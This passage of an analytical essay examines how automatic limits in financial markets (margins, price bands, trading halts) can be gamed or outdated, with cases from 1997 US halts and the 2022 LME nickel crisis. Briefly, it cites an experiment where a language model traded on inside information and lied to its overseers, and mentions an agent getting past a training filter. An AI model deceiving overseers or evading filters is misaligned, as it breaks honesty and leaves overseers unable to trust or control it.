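Futures traders already face a limit that a formula adjusts for volatility. A clearing house stands between buyers and sellers and covers the loss if one of them can't pay. It requires every trader to deposit margin, which limits the size of a position. At a margin rate of 3%, a trader with $6 million can hold futures worth at most $200 million. Clearing houses generally raise the rate when prices become more volatile, so the limit tightens in a crisis, while a price band scaled to volatility widens.

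Suppose, with invented numbers, that the margin rate is three times the standard deviation of daily price moves. A fund has $6 million in cash and holds $100 million of futures. The standard deviation is 1%, so the fund needs $3 million of margin, half its cash. Then a turbulent week leaves prices 2% lower and doubles the standard deviation to 2%.

The fund has lost $2 million, so it has $4 million left and a position worth $98 million. At the new rate of 6%, it needs $5.88 million in margin. Its cash supports only $66.7 million of futures, so it has to sell about $31 million unless it can find more cash. At the old rate, it would have needed $2.94 million and could have kept the whole position. If many funds have to sell in the same week, prices fall further, volatility rises again and the formula raises the margin requirement again. Economists call this procyclicality, because the rule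 amplifies the swing that it responds to.

Keeping the rate at 3% would avoid the forced sales but leave the clearing house exposed. If price moves followed a bell curve, a loss larger than the margin would happen on about one day in 15, compared with one in 740 at the higher rate. Real markets have more extreme days than a bell curve predicts, so such losses would probably be more frequent at both rates.

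A floor under the margin rate reduces forced sales, but it makes trading more expensive in calm periods, when the danger seems remote and traders are most likely to object. At a 3% margin, a fund that always holds as much as its $6 million allows starts with $200 million of futures and has to sell about $163 million after the same week. With a floor of 4.5%, it starts with $133 million and has to sell $75 million. A learning program could instead set margins too low, which Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) warn in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* may encourage people to take more risk.

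### Baselines that actors can move

Actors can change a limit based on recent behaviour in a way they can't change a fixed one, because they supply the data. In the earlier fuel depot example, the allowance was fixed at 10 litres a day and ordinary losses were 6, so a patient thief could take up to 4 litres a day indefinitely.

Now suppose the depot resets this allowance every month to the previous month's average daily loss plus 4 litres. In the first month the thief takes 4 litres a day, which brings the average loss to 10 litres and the next allowance to 14. Because each month's theft raises the next month's allowance, he takes 8 litres a day in the second month and 48 by the twelfth. Over twelve 30-day months he gets 9,360 litres without setting off the alarm, compared with 1,440 under the fixed allowance.

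A ceiling on the daily allowance restores the guarantee. If the formula can set any allowance up to 12 litres, and the alarm goes off when the running total exceeds 200 litres, the loss before an alarm can't exceed 200 litres plus 12 litres a day, whatever the thief does to the data. The depot can still adjust the allowance for seasonal changes up to that ceiling, but a higher allowance would need a person's approval.

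A limit based on the mean daily move is easier to manipulate than one based on the median, or middle value. If the limit is ten times the mean, a share that normally moves 1% a day has a 10% limit. A manipulator who makes it swing by 3% on four days out of 20 raises the mean to 1.4% and the limit to 14%. The median would still be 1%, and the manipulator would have to distort about half of the days to change it. But a limit based on the median would also be slow to adjust when volatility rises for reasons other than manipulation.

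CME's rolling window has a similar weakness, because trades set its highest and lowest prices and a halt restarts it. A trader who wanted the limit to move sooner could try to trigger a halt. That would be expensive in a busy market such as crude oil, but less so in a thinly traded one.

### Random and undisclosed thresholds

If actors do harm by positioning themselves around a known threshold, whoever sets it could make it unpredictable and leave the rule otherwise unchanged. Subrahmanyam, who modelled the magnet effect in 1994, argued in a 1995 paper for some randomness in the trigger for trading halts. As Sifat, Mohamad and Hamid summarise his reasoning in *An investigation of magnet effect via overnight returns* (2018), well-informed traders withdraw when a halt looks likely, to avoid triggering it, and this makes trading harder for everyone else. They have less reason to withdraw if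 they can't be sure where the trigger is.

Suppose an exchange replaces its 7% threshold with one that it draws secretly each morning, with every value between 6% and 8% equally likely. When the market is down 6.9%, another 0.1-point fall would be certain to halt trading under the old rule, but has only about a 9% chance of doing so under the new one. When the market is down 6%, the same fall now has a 5% chance of triggering a halt, up from zero. Some sellers would therefore act earlier, so the random threshold spreads the incentive to sell before a halt over a wider range of prices without removing it.

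A learning program could work out the range of possible thresholds after watching enough halts, but it couldn't learn the day's threshold in advance. A random threshold is therefore harder to learn than a fixed one that is kept secret. Halts are also harder to predict when officials can choose when to call them, though traders may learn the officials' habits.

Randomness is less useful against an actor who wants to stay under a limit. The program described earlier earns $1 for each order and pays a $1,000 fine for exceeding the cap. If the exchange redraws the cap at random every second, anywhere between 250 and 350 orders, each order above 250 adds one percentage point to the chance of a fine. That order earns $1 but adds $10 to the expected fine, so a program with precise control sends exactly 250. Programs now bunch at the bottom of the range, and the exchange could have achieved the same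 result with a fixed cap of 250.

In an EU consultation, ESMA proposed that exchanges publish information at least once a year on when their halts and price bands had been triggered. Several respondents worried that detailed data could mislead the public and damage confidence in the market, and some warned that it could help manipulators. They suggested giving the statistics only to national regulators. Another respondent wanted exchanges to announce every trigger on their websites in real time.

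ESMA dropped the annual publication and added qualitative information on triggers to exchanges' reports to regulators. Under the draft, exchanges would still publish how the mechanism works, the minimum length of a halt, the boundaries of any price band and information about the reference price. They would not have to publish the detailed parameters behind their halts. They could also keep their caps on orders per second confidential, unlike the Chinese exchanges, which published a figure of 300.

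Keeping the thresholds and trigger statistics secret probably hides little from a fast trading firm. Everyone in the market can see when trading stops, so a firm that records prices can build its own list of triggers and estimate the thresholds. It could find an order cap by sending orders faster until the exchange rejected some. Academics and small investors, who don't keep such records, lose more from the missing statistics. Clapham's results for public and secret limits also give little support to secrecy.

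ESMA sent its draft to the European Commission on 10 April 2025, and the draft will bind exchanges only if the Commission adopts it. The Commission has since taken up a separate part of the same report, on data reporting and caps on certain share trades, in an act that doesn't cover trading halts. The EU directive behind the draft is already law. As amended in 2024, it requires member states to make exchanges publish the circumstances that lead to a halt and the principles for setting the main parameters, but not the thresholds themselves. ESMA said its earlier guidelines would continue to apply until new standards took effect.

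### Danielsson and Uthemann's automatic facilities

Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada think AI will require a more active response. They accept that trading halts have contained the volatility caused by high-frequency trading, but argue that halts may fail against AI systems that anticipate the authorities' response and work around it across several markets.

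Their model describes a financial system under stress. Each investor decides whether to stay or to run, meaning to sell assets or withdraw funding. Staying costs *c* and pays *b* if there is no crisis, while running pays nothing either way. A crisis happens if the share of investors who run exceeds the system's resilience, a number between 0 and 1. The only difference between people and AI in this part of the model is speed. AI investors always get out when they try, while people succeed with probability *p*. If AI makes up a share *μ* of investors, a crisis happens whenever resilience is below

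(*c*/*b*) × [(1 − *μ*)*p* + *μ*]

For example, if *c* is half of *b* and people succeed 60% of the time, the critical level is 0.30 with only human investors and 0.40 when half of the investors are AI. A system with a resilience of 0.35 would therefore survive in the first case but collapse in the second. Fast sellers do more damage to those who stay, which gives everyone a stronger reason to sell.

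The model supports the claim that speed makes markets more fragile, but it doesn't test whether AI can get around a halt, because it contains no halts and its AI investors don't learn. A simple program that always sold quickly would have the same effect. The warning about halts is a plausible conjecture that the earlier experiments on learning programs neither confirm nor rule out.

*How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025) proposes two remedies. One is a lending facility that starts automatically when market indicators reach preset levels. Banks, and perhaps other large firms, could then borrow cash or securities from the central bank without waiting for a committee to decide. This fixed limit works better when market participants know about it. If AI traders expect the central bank to stop a fall at a certain point, they gain nothing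 from joining a run that is profitable only if prices fall further.

People may take more risk if they expect help, a problem economists call moral hazard. Suppose an asset costs $100 and is equally likely to end up worth $115 or $75. Its average value is $95, so it's a bad purchase. Now suppose the central bank will lend $90 against it, and the borrower can keep the cash and hand over the asset if its price collapses. The buyer ends up with either $115 or $90, an average of $102.50, so the purchase becomes profitable at the central bank's expense. If the central bank lends only $80, the average drops to $97.50 and the purchase no longer pays. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest agreeing on collateral in advance and lending less than it is worth. However, smaller loans also do less to stop a run.

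Danielsson and Uthemann's other remedy comes closest to a limit that adjusts itself. A central bank would run its own AI system, trained jointly with other authorities and linked to the AI systems of private firms. The central bank's system would query the firms' systems for their responses to a possible intervention, add up the responses, send back the result and repeat the process. In a crisis, it would test several interventions this way and carry out the best one, either automatically or under human supervision. The Bank of England has run a similar exercise with people at financial firms, but Danielsson and Uthemann expect the AI version to be much faster and to allow more rounds.

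Some of the best objections come from their own work. They argue that AI is least reliable in a crisis, because every crisis differs from the last and nobody has data on how politicians, bankers and regulators will react to the next one. This problem affects the central bank's system as much as a private one. The preset lending facility is less vulnerable, since lending against good collateral doesn't require understanding the crisis, though its trigger could still measure the wrong thing.

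The private systems might also give false answers. Danielsson and Uthemann cite an experiment in which a language model, told to make profits and obey securities law, traded on inside information and then lied about it to its overseers. A firm that expects its AI system's answers to influence a rescue has a reason to exaggerate how badly it would react. The central bank could compare past answers with what firms did, but it would have few crises to compare.

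Authorities may struggle to build such a system. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025), which Danielsson directs, expects the gap in AI use between private firms and their supervisors to widen, because supervisors have less money and compete for scarce experts. Danielsson and Uthemann think central banks will probably have to rely on outside suppliers, and they expect most private firms to buy from the same few companies. The safeguard could then miss the same risks as the traders it is supposed to restrain.

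### Whether people could follow a learning safeguard

Danielsson and Uthemann argue that human experts can't effectively oversee AI that operates at machine speed. If they are right, a central bank's staff couldn't effectively oversee its own fast AI system either. They could watch it lend billions in a few minutes without knowing whether it had detected a real run or misread the data. *How authorities should tackle AI challenges*, a World Commerce Review column that draws on the same research, argues that authorities should stop insisting on explainable AI models in private firms. Supervisors who accepted unexplainable models at banks would find it harder to insist that their own system be explainable.

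A fixed limit is much easier to audit. Anyone can check whether the S&P 500 fell 7% and whether trading stopped. After a mistake, investigators can find the faulty number and work out what would have happened with a different one. With a system that learns, they would need a saved copy of the exact version that made the decision, because the current version may respond differently to the same data.

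People can still limit the damage without understanding every decision. A central bank could let its system choose when to lend and to whom, but set a fixed maximum of, say, $20 billion a day and require a minimum amount of collateral for each loan. A safety filter limits a learning robot in the same way, except that here the system being limited is itself a safeguard. The maximum protects the central bank from lending too much, but it can't guarantee that the system will lend enough, or at the right time, to stop a run.

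The central bank could also stop the system from learning between reviews and have staff test and approve a new version every few months. Staff would then know which system was running and how it had behaved in tests, but traders would again have months to adapt to it.

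## The human work that automatic limits still need

People who work with automatic limits have to do more than test new versions of a learning system. After an ordinary halt or price band takes effect, someone may have to decide when to resume trading, which trades to cancel, and whether to override or change the rule. People can write down much of this in advance, but not all.

US exchanges have gone furthest in automating how trading resumes. On each of the four days in March 2020 with a market-wide halt, the New York Stock Exchange opened a conference call with other exchanges and regulators before the S&P 500 had fallen 7%, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022). The call stayed open until every share was trading again. But nobody on it had to decide whether the market was fit to reopen, because a timer ended each halt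 and trading then resumed under the exchanges' reopening rules. All the shares in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of the halt, and everything else within 30.

The exchanges cancelled about 5,000 options trades that went through after the halts had begun. This was a simple decision, since no trades should have taken place. After the flash crash, people had to choose the 60% cut-off for cancelling trades that were already done. An exchange can publish such a percentage in advance, but when prices are moving wildly, someone still has to judge what the fair price was.

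A rule can also specify who may override it, by how much and for how long. Citigroup's staff tripled a threshold in March 2020 and left it at that level for two years. If the change had expired after a week, someone would have had to decide whether to renew it. But no rule can settle in advance whether a particular emergency justifies an override.

Reviews also need human judgment, because a rule can set when they happen but not what they conclude. ESMA's draft would require one every year. US exchanges must now send the SEC an analysis and recommendations within six months of any market-wide halt. They added this duty after the SEC questioned why their proposal had no ongoing check on whether the design still made sense. Reviewers can disagree about the same evidence. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts of March 2020 appeared to calm the market. The SEC read the same study and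 agreed that the halts had done no apparent harm, but it called the evidence on volatility inconclusive.

### A threshold that shrank as the market rose

When US exchanges adopted market-wide halts in 1988, they set the thresholds in points of the Dow Jones index, not percentages. A fall of 250 points (about 12% at the time) stopped trading for an hour, and a fall of 400 points (about 19%) stopped it for two hours.

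The President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998), which consists of the Treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC, had proposed these numbers. It expected quarterly reviews to keep them near the original percentages. But the exchanges did not change either number for more than eight years, while the Dow more than doubled. By July 1996, a fall of 250 points was only 4.5%. The SEC and the CFTC urged the exchanges to raise the thresholds, and in early 1997 the exchanges raised them to 350 and 550 points. The SEC accepted this as an improvement but still thought the numbers were too low.

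On 27 October 1997, trading stopped when the Dow had fallen 350 points, or 4.54%. It had fallen that far in percentage terms on 11 earlier days since 1945. Staff of the President's Working Group on Financial Markets found that the market had been working well. Brokers were not short of cash, few firms had trouble carrying out orders, and most traders spent the halt waiting for it to end. The staff called both this halt and the second one, which closed the market half an hour early, unnecessary. At the original 12%, the first threshold would have been about 926 points, so the day's total fall of 554 points would not have reached it. The Dow rose 4.7% the next day.

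The outdated thresholds may also have made the fall worse. Shares in the S&P 500 fell by 0.01% a minute during the morning, 0.03% a minute from 1:03 p.m. until the first halt, and 0.10% a minute after trading resumed. The staff saw no clear magnet effect before the first halt. At 1:59 p.m. the Dow had come within seven points of the threshold and then recovered by about 70. The staff thought fear of an early close might have sped up the selling before the second halt, but they could not be sure from one afternoon's trading.

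These thresholds failed even without anyone gaming them, because they stayed fixed as the market grew. In April 1998 the exchanges switched to percentages, with halts at falls of 10%, 20% and 30%. They converted the percentages into points at the start of each quarter, using the average closing value of the Dow in the previous month.

This automated the arithmetic, but people still had to choose the percentages. On 6 May 2010 the market fell about 9% without reaching the first threshold. The SEC approved the present thresholds of 7%, 13% and 20% two years later. Exchanges now recalculate the matching index levels every day.

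In 1988 the New York Stock Exchange proposed another limit set in points, which restricted arbitrage between index futures and the shares in the index whenever the Dow had moved 50 points from the previous close. Fifty points was about 2.5% of the Dow at first but only about 0.6% by early 1998. The restriction applied about twice a month in 1991 and more than once per trading day by 1997. The exchange's first proposal would have let it adjust the number of points to stay near 2.5%, but the limit was still 50 points ten years later.

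### Nickel on the London Metal Exchange

In March 2022, staff at the London Metal Exchange (LME), which runs the largest market in industrial metal futures, changed a limit several times in two days, and the result was much worse than in 1997. Nickel was scarce, and Russia, a major producer, had just invaded Ukraine. Some firms had large short positions, which lose money when the price rises. Most of these positions were in private deals that the exchange could not see. As the price rose, the firms had to deposit more margin or buy nickel to close their positions, and their purchases pushed the price up further.

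The LME had two price bands. One limited the gap between consecutive trades. The other, the static band, limited how far the price could move in about an hour. It was so wide that it had never blocked a trade in any metal. The FCA reconstructed what happened the first time it did.

Early on Monday 7 March, the nickel price hit the static band. Staff in Hong Kong, who watched the market during London's night, widened the band from $2,350 to $6,000 in four steps. They also asked staff in London whether the exchange should pause trading, as the Shanghai Futures Exchange had done automatically when its nickel contract rose 12%, and were told that the LME didn't use such pauses. Nickel ended the day 66% higher, at $48,075 a tonne.

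That afternoon, a committee with the power to intervene considered a price limit. Its members worried about unintended consequences and wanted more work on the rules and the right percentage. Most expected the price to fall when trading reopened. Nobody asked how the price could have risen so far if the bands were working, or told the Hong Kong staff to phone if it kept rising.

On Tuesday the market opened at 1:00 a.m. London time. By 4:49 the nickel price had reached $60,000, and traders were phoning and emailing to complain that the bands were rejecting their orders. The Hong Kong staff switched off both bands, and at 6:08 nickel traded at $101,365.

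The staff had been trained to deal with typing errors and faulty programs, and they believed their job was to let every genuine trade through. They emailed warnings to mailboxes that nobody read at night. A board member happened to wake at about 5:30 and saw the price on his phone. Managers began to discuss a suspension at 6:07, agreed on it at a meeting that started around 7:30 and stopped trading at 8:15. They did not learn that the bands had been off until about the next day.

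With the static band at $6,000, the price could not have passed $72,000 by 6:08, even if the band had reset twice since 4:49. That would have given managers more time, but the firms with short positions would still have needed to buy. Clifford Chance's *FCA LME Fine Highlights Disorderly Market Control Weaknesses* (2025) notes that the FCA did not rule on whether working bands would have been enough.

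By the time trading stopped, the managers had only bad options. Nickel was at about $80,000, and at that price the exchange's members would have owed $19.7 billion in margin that morning. Several would probably have defaulted. The LME instead cancelled every nickel trade since midnight. The FCA puts the notional value of those trades (the value of the metal in the contracts) at $13.4 billion. People who had sold at very high prices lost their gains, though the notional value doesn't measure anyone's loss. The nickel market stayed shut until 16 March, and it did not reopen during Asian hours for a year.

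### Court rulings and the new daily limit

The hedge fund Elliott Associates and the trading firm Jane Street sued the exchange for $472 million over the cancelled trades. London's High Court ruled in November 2023 that the LME could cancel trades in exceptional circumstances and did not have to consult traders first, as Insurance Journal (2023) reported. The Court of Appeal dismissed Elliott's appeal in *Elliott Associates LP v The London Metal Exchange* (2024). According to City AM's *Elliott’s appeal over London Metal Exchange nickel shutdown dismissed*, the court said the law required the LME to have the power to cancel trades after such extreme price moves. On 29 January 2025, the Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal, according to the LME.

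It therefore took nearly three years to confirm a decision that managers had made in a morning. Brick Court Chambers' *Court of Appeal rejects $12 billion challenge to London Metal Exchange* (2024) explains that UK exchanges also have legal immunity from most damages claims over their regulatory work, though not from claims under human rights law. An exchange can state in advance that it may cancel trades, and UK law will largely protect it when it cancels them. But this makes it harder for traders to predict which of their trades will stand.

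In March 2025 the FCA fined the LME £9.2 million for weak controls before the cancellation, including the lack of an adequate policy on its price bands. The LME had no written rule on whether staff could switch the bands off. Doing so had become an informal practice over several years, and an internal report in October 2021 had warned that it left the market unprotected against mistaken trades.

When nickel trading resumed, a new LME rule limited each day's price move to 15% from the previous close. Nickel had closed at about $29,000 on Friday 4 March. Under that limit, it would have taken at least nine trading days to reach the peak it reached on the second. In nine days, managers could have found out who held the short positions. But firms that needed to buy might have found no sellers at the limit, and their losses would have kept growing. The LME also introduced weekly reports on private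 positions, because a price limit alone would not have revealed them.

### How long people took to change a limit

The LME needed eight days to put a new limit in place. US exchanges started pausing individual shares on 10 June 2010, five weeks after the flash crash of 6 May. The price bands that replaced these pauses took much longer, as the dates in Moise and Flaherty show. The exchanges filed their plan on 5 April 2011, 11 months after the crash. The SEC approved it as a trial on 31 May 2012, almost 14 months later. The first bands took effect ten months after that, on 8 April 2013, and the bands did not cover all shares for the whole day until 12 May 2014.

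The table compares these lags with others. Each lag starts at the first clear public sign of trouble, so the true revision lag may be longer.

| Limit | Sign of trouble | Change | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's market-wide halts | Early close, 4 January 2016 | Suspended, 8 January 2016 | 4 days |
| LME nickel bands | Price doubled overnight, 8 March 2022 | 15% daily limit, 16 March 2022 | 8 days |
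| Citigroup's order checks in London | Mistaken orders, 2 May 2022 | Limit on whole baskets, by 13 May 2022 | 11 days |
| US single shares, interim | Flash crash, 6 May 2010 | 10% pauses, 10 June 2010 | 5 weeks |
| CME's overnight limit | Futures stuck at 5%, 9 March 2020 | 7% limit, 12 October 2020 | 7 months |
| US export limits on AI chips | A800 on sale, November 2022 | New thresholds, October 2023 | 11 months |
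| US market-wide halts in points | Regulators' warning, July 1996 | Percentages, April 1998 | 21 months |
| US single shares, price bands | Flash crash, 6 May 2010 | Bands on all shares all day, 12 May 2014 | 4 years |
| China's 5% limit for ST shares | Study published, 2017 | 10% limit, 6 July 2026 | Over 8½ years |

The table lists well-known cases, not a random sample, and some of the starting points are debatable, especially the 2017 study of Chinese shares. It also leaves out limits that fail without anyone noticing.

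People acted fastest when they only had to switch something off, as in China, or when one organisation could change its own system. OpenAI's staff could stop a training run without first repairing the filter that an agent had got past. By contrast, the US price bands needed a new design, agreement among more than a dozen exchanges and a regulator's approval. Even keeping a rule can be slow. The New York Stock Exchange asked in July 2021 to make the market-wide halts permanent with the same thresholds, and the SEC agreed in March 2022.

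Temporary rules can shorten the wait for protection. The 10% pauses of 2010 had faults, but they protected some shares while the exchanges worked on something better. An exchange could prepare a temporary rule before a crisis, which might have helped the LME's committee on the afternoon of 7 March.

### How much of the time a limit is exposed

A simple model, offered only as an illustration, shows how these lags interact with the speed of learning. Suppose actors need *L* days to learn to exploit a limit, and people revise it every *R* days. Each revision forces the actors to start again. If *L* is shorter than *R*, they exploit the limit for a share of the time equal to

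1 − *L*/*R*

If people revise a limit once a year, actors who need 30 days to learn it exploit it for 92% of the year. Actors who need only 3 days exploit it for 99% of the year.

| Time between revisions | Actors learn in 30 days | Actors learn in 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 92% | 99% |
| 90 days | 67% | 97% |
| 30 days | 0% | 90% |
| 7 days | 0% | 57% |

Faster learning therefore makes much more difference to a limit that people revise every month than to one they revise once a year. Slow learners already exploit a limit revised yearly most of the time, so faster learning adds little. Monthly revision stops slow learners completely, but fast learners can still exploit the limit for 27 days out of 30.

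The damage from this exposure depends on how much harm actors can do in a day. If a separate cap holds the damage to $1 million a day and people revise the limit once a year, the slow learners cause $335 million of damage a year and the fast ones $362 million. Lowering the cap to $100,000 a day reduces the fast learners' damage to $36.2 million a year. To get the same reduction without lowering the cap, people would have to revise the limit about every three days and eight hours.

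This works only if the cap holds no matter what the actors learn and covers all their accounts together. Some harms also can't be spread over days. If a single success could bankrupt a clearing house, it matters little whether the limit is exposed 92% or 99% of the time.

People often revise a limit when they notice a problem rather than on a fixed date. If they take *V* days to replace it once actors have begun to exploit it, the exposed share is *V*/(*L* + *V*). With a lag of eight days, like the LME's, the share is 21% for the slow learners and 73% for the fast ones. With a lag of four years, it is at least 98% for both, so learning speed matters much less when people are slow to replace the limit.

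The model overstates what a revision achieves, because actors rarely start from nothing. Large investors in Shenzhen already knew how to profit from a 10% limit and only had to apply the method at 5%. Actors may adapt to a new number in a day, but could need months if the limit starts measuring something else. The model also overstates how often limits are exposed, because it counts a limit as exposed whenever actors have adapted to it, even if it still does its job, as an order cap can when programs stay just below it.

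In the model, every revision also repairs the limit. But on the night of 7 March 2022, the LME's staff revised the static band four times, too quickly for any trader to learn each new limit. Each revision widened the band, because the staff were adjusting it to the prices that traders wanted to pay.
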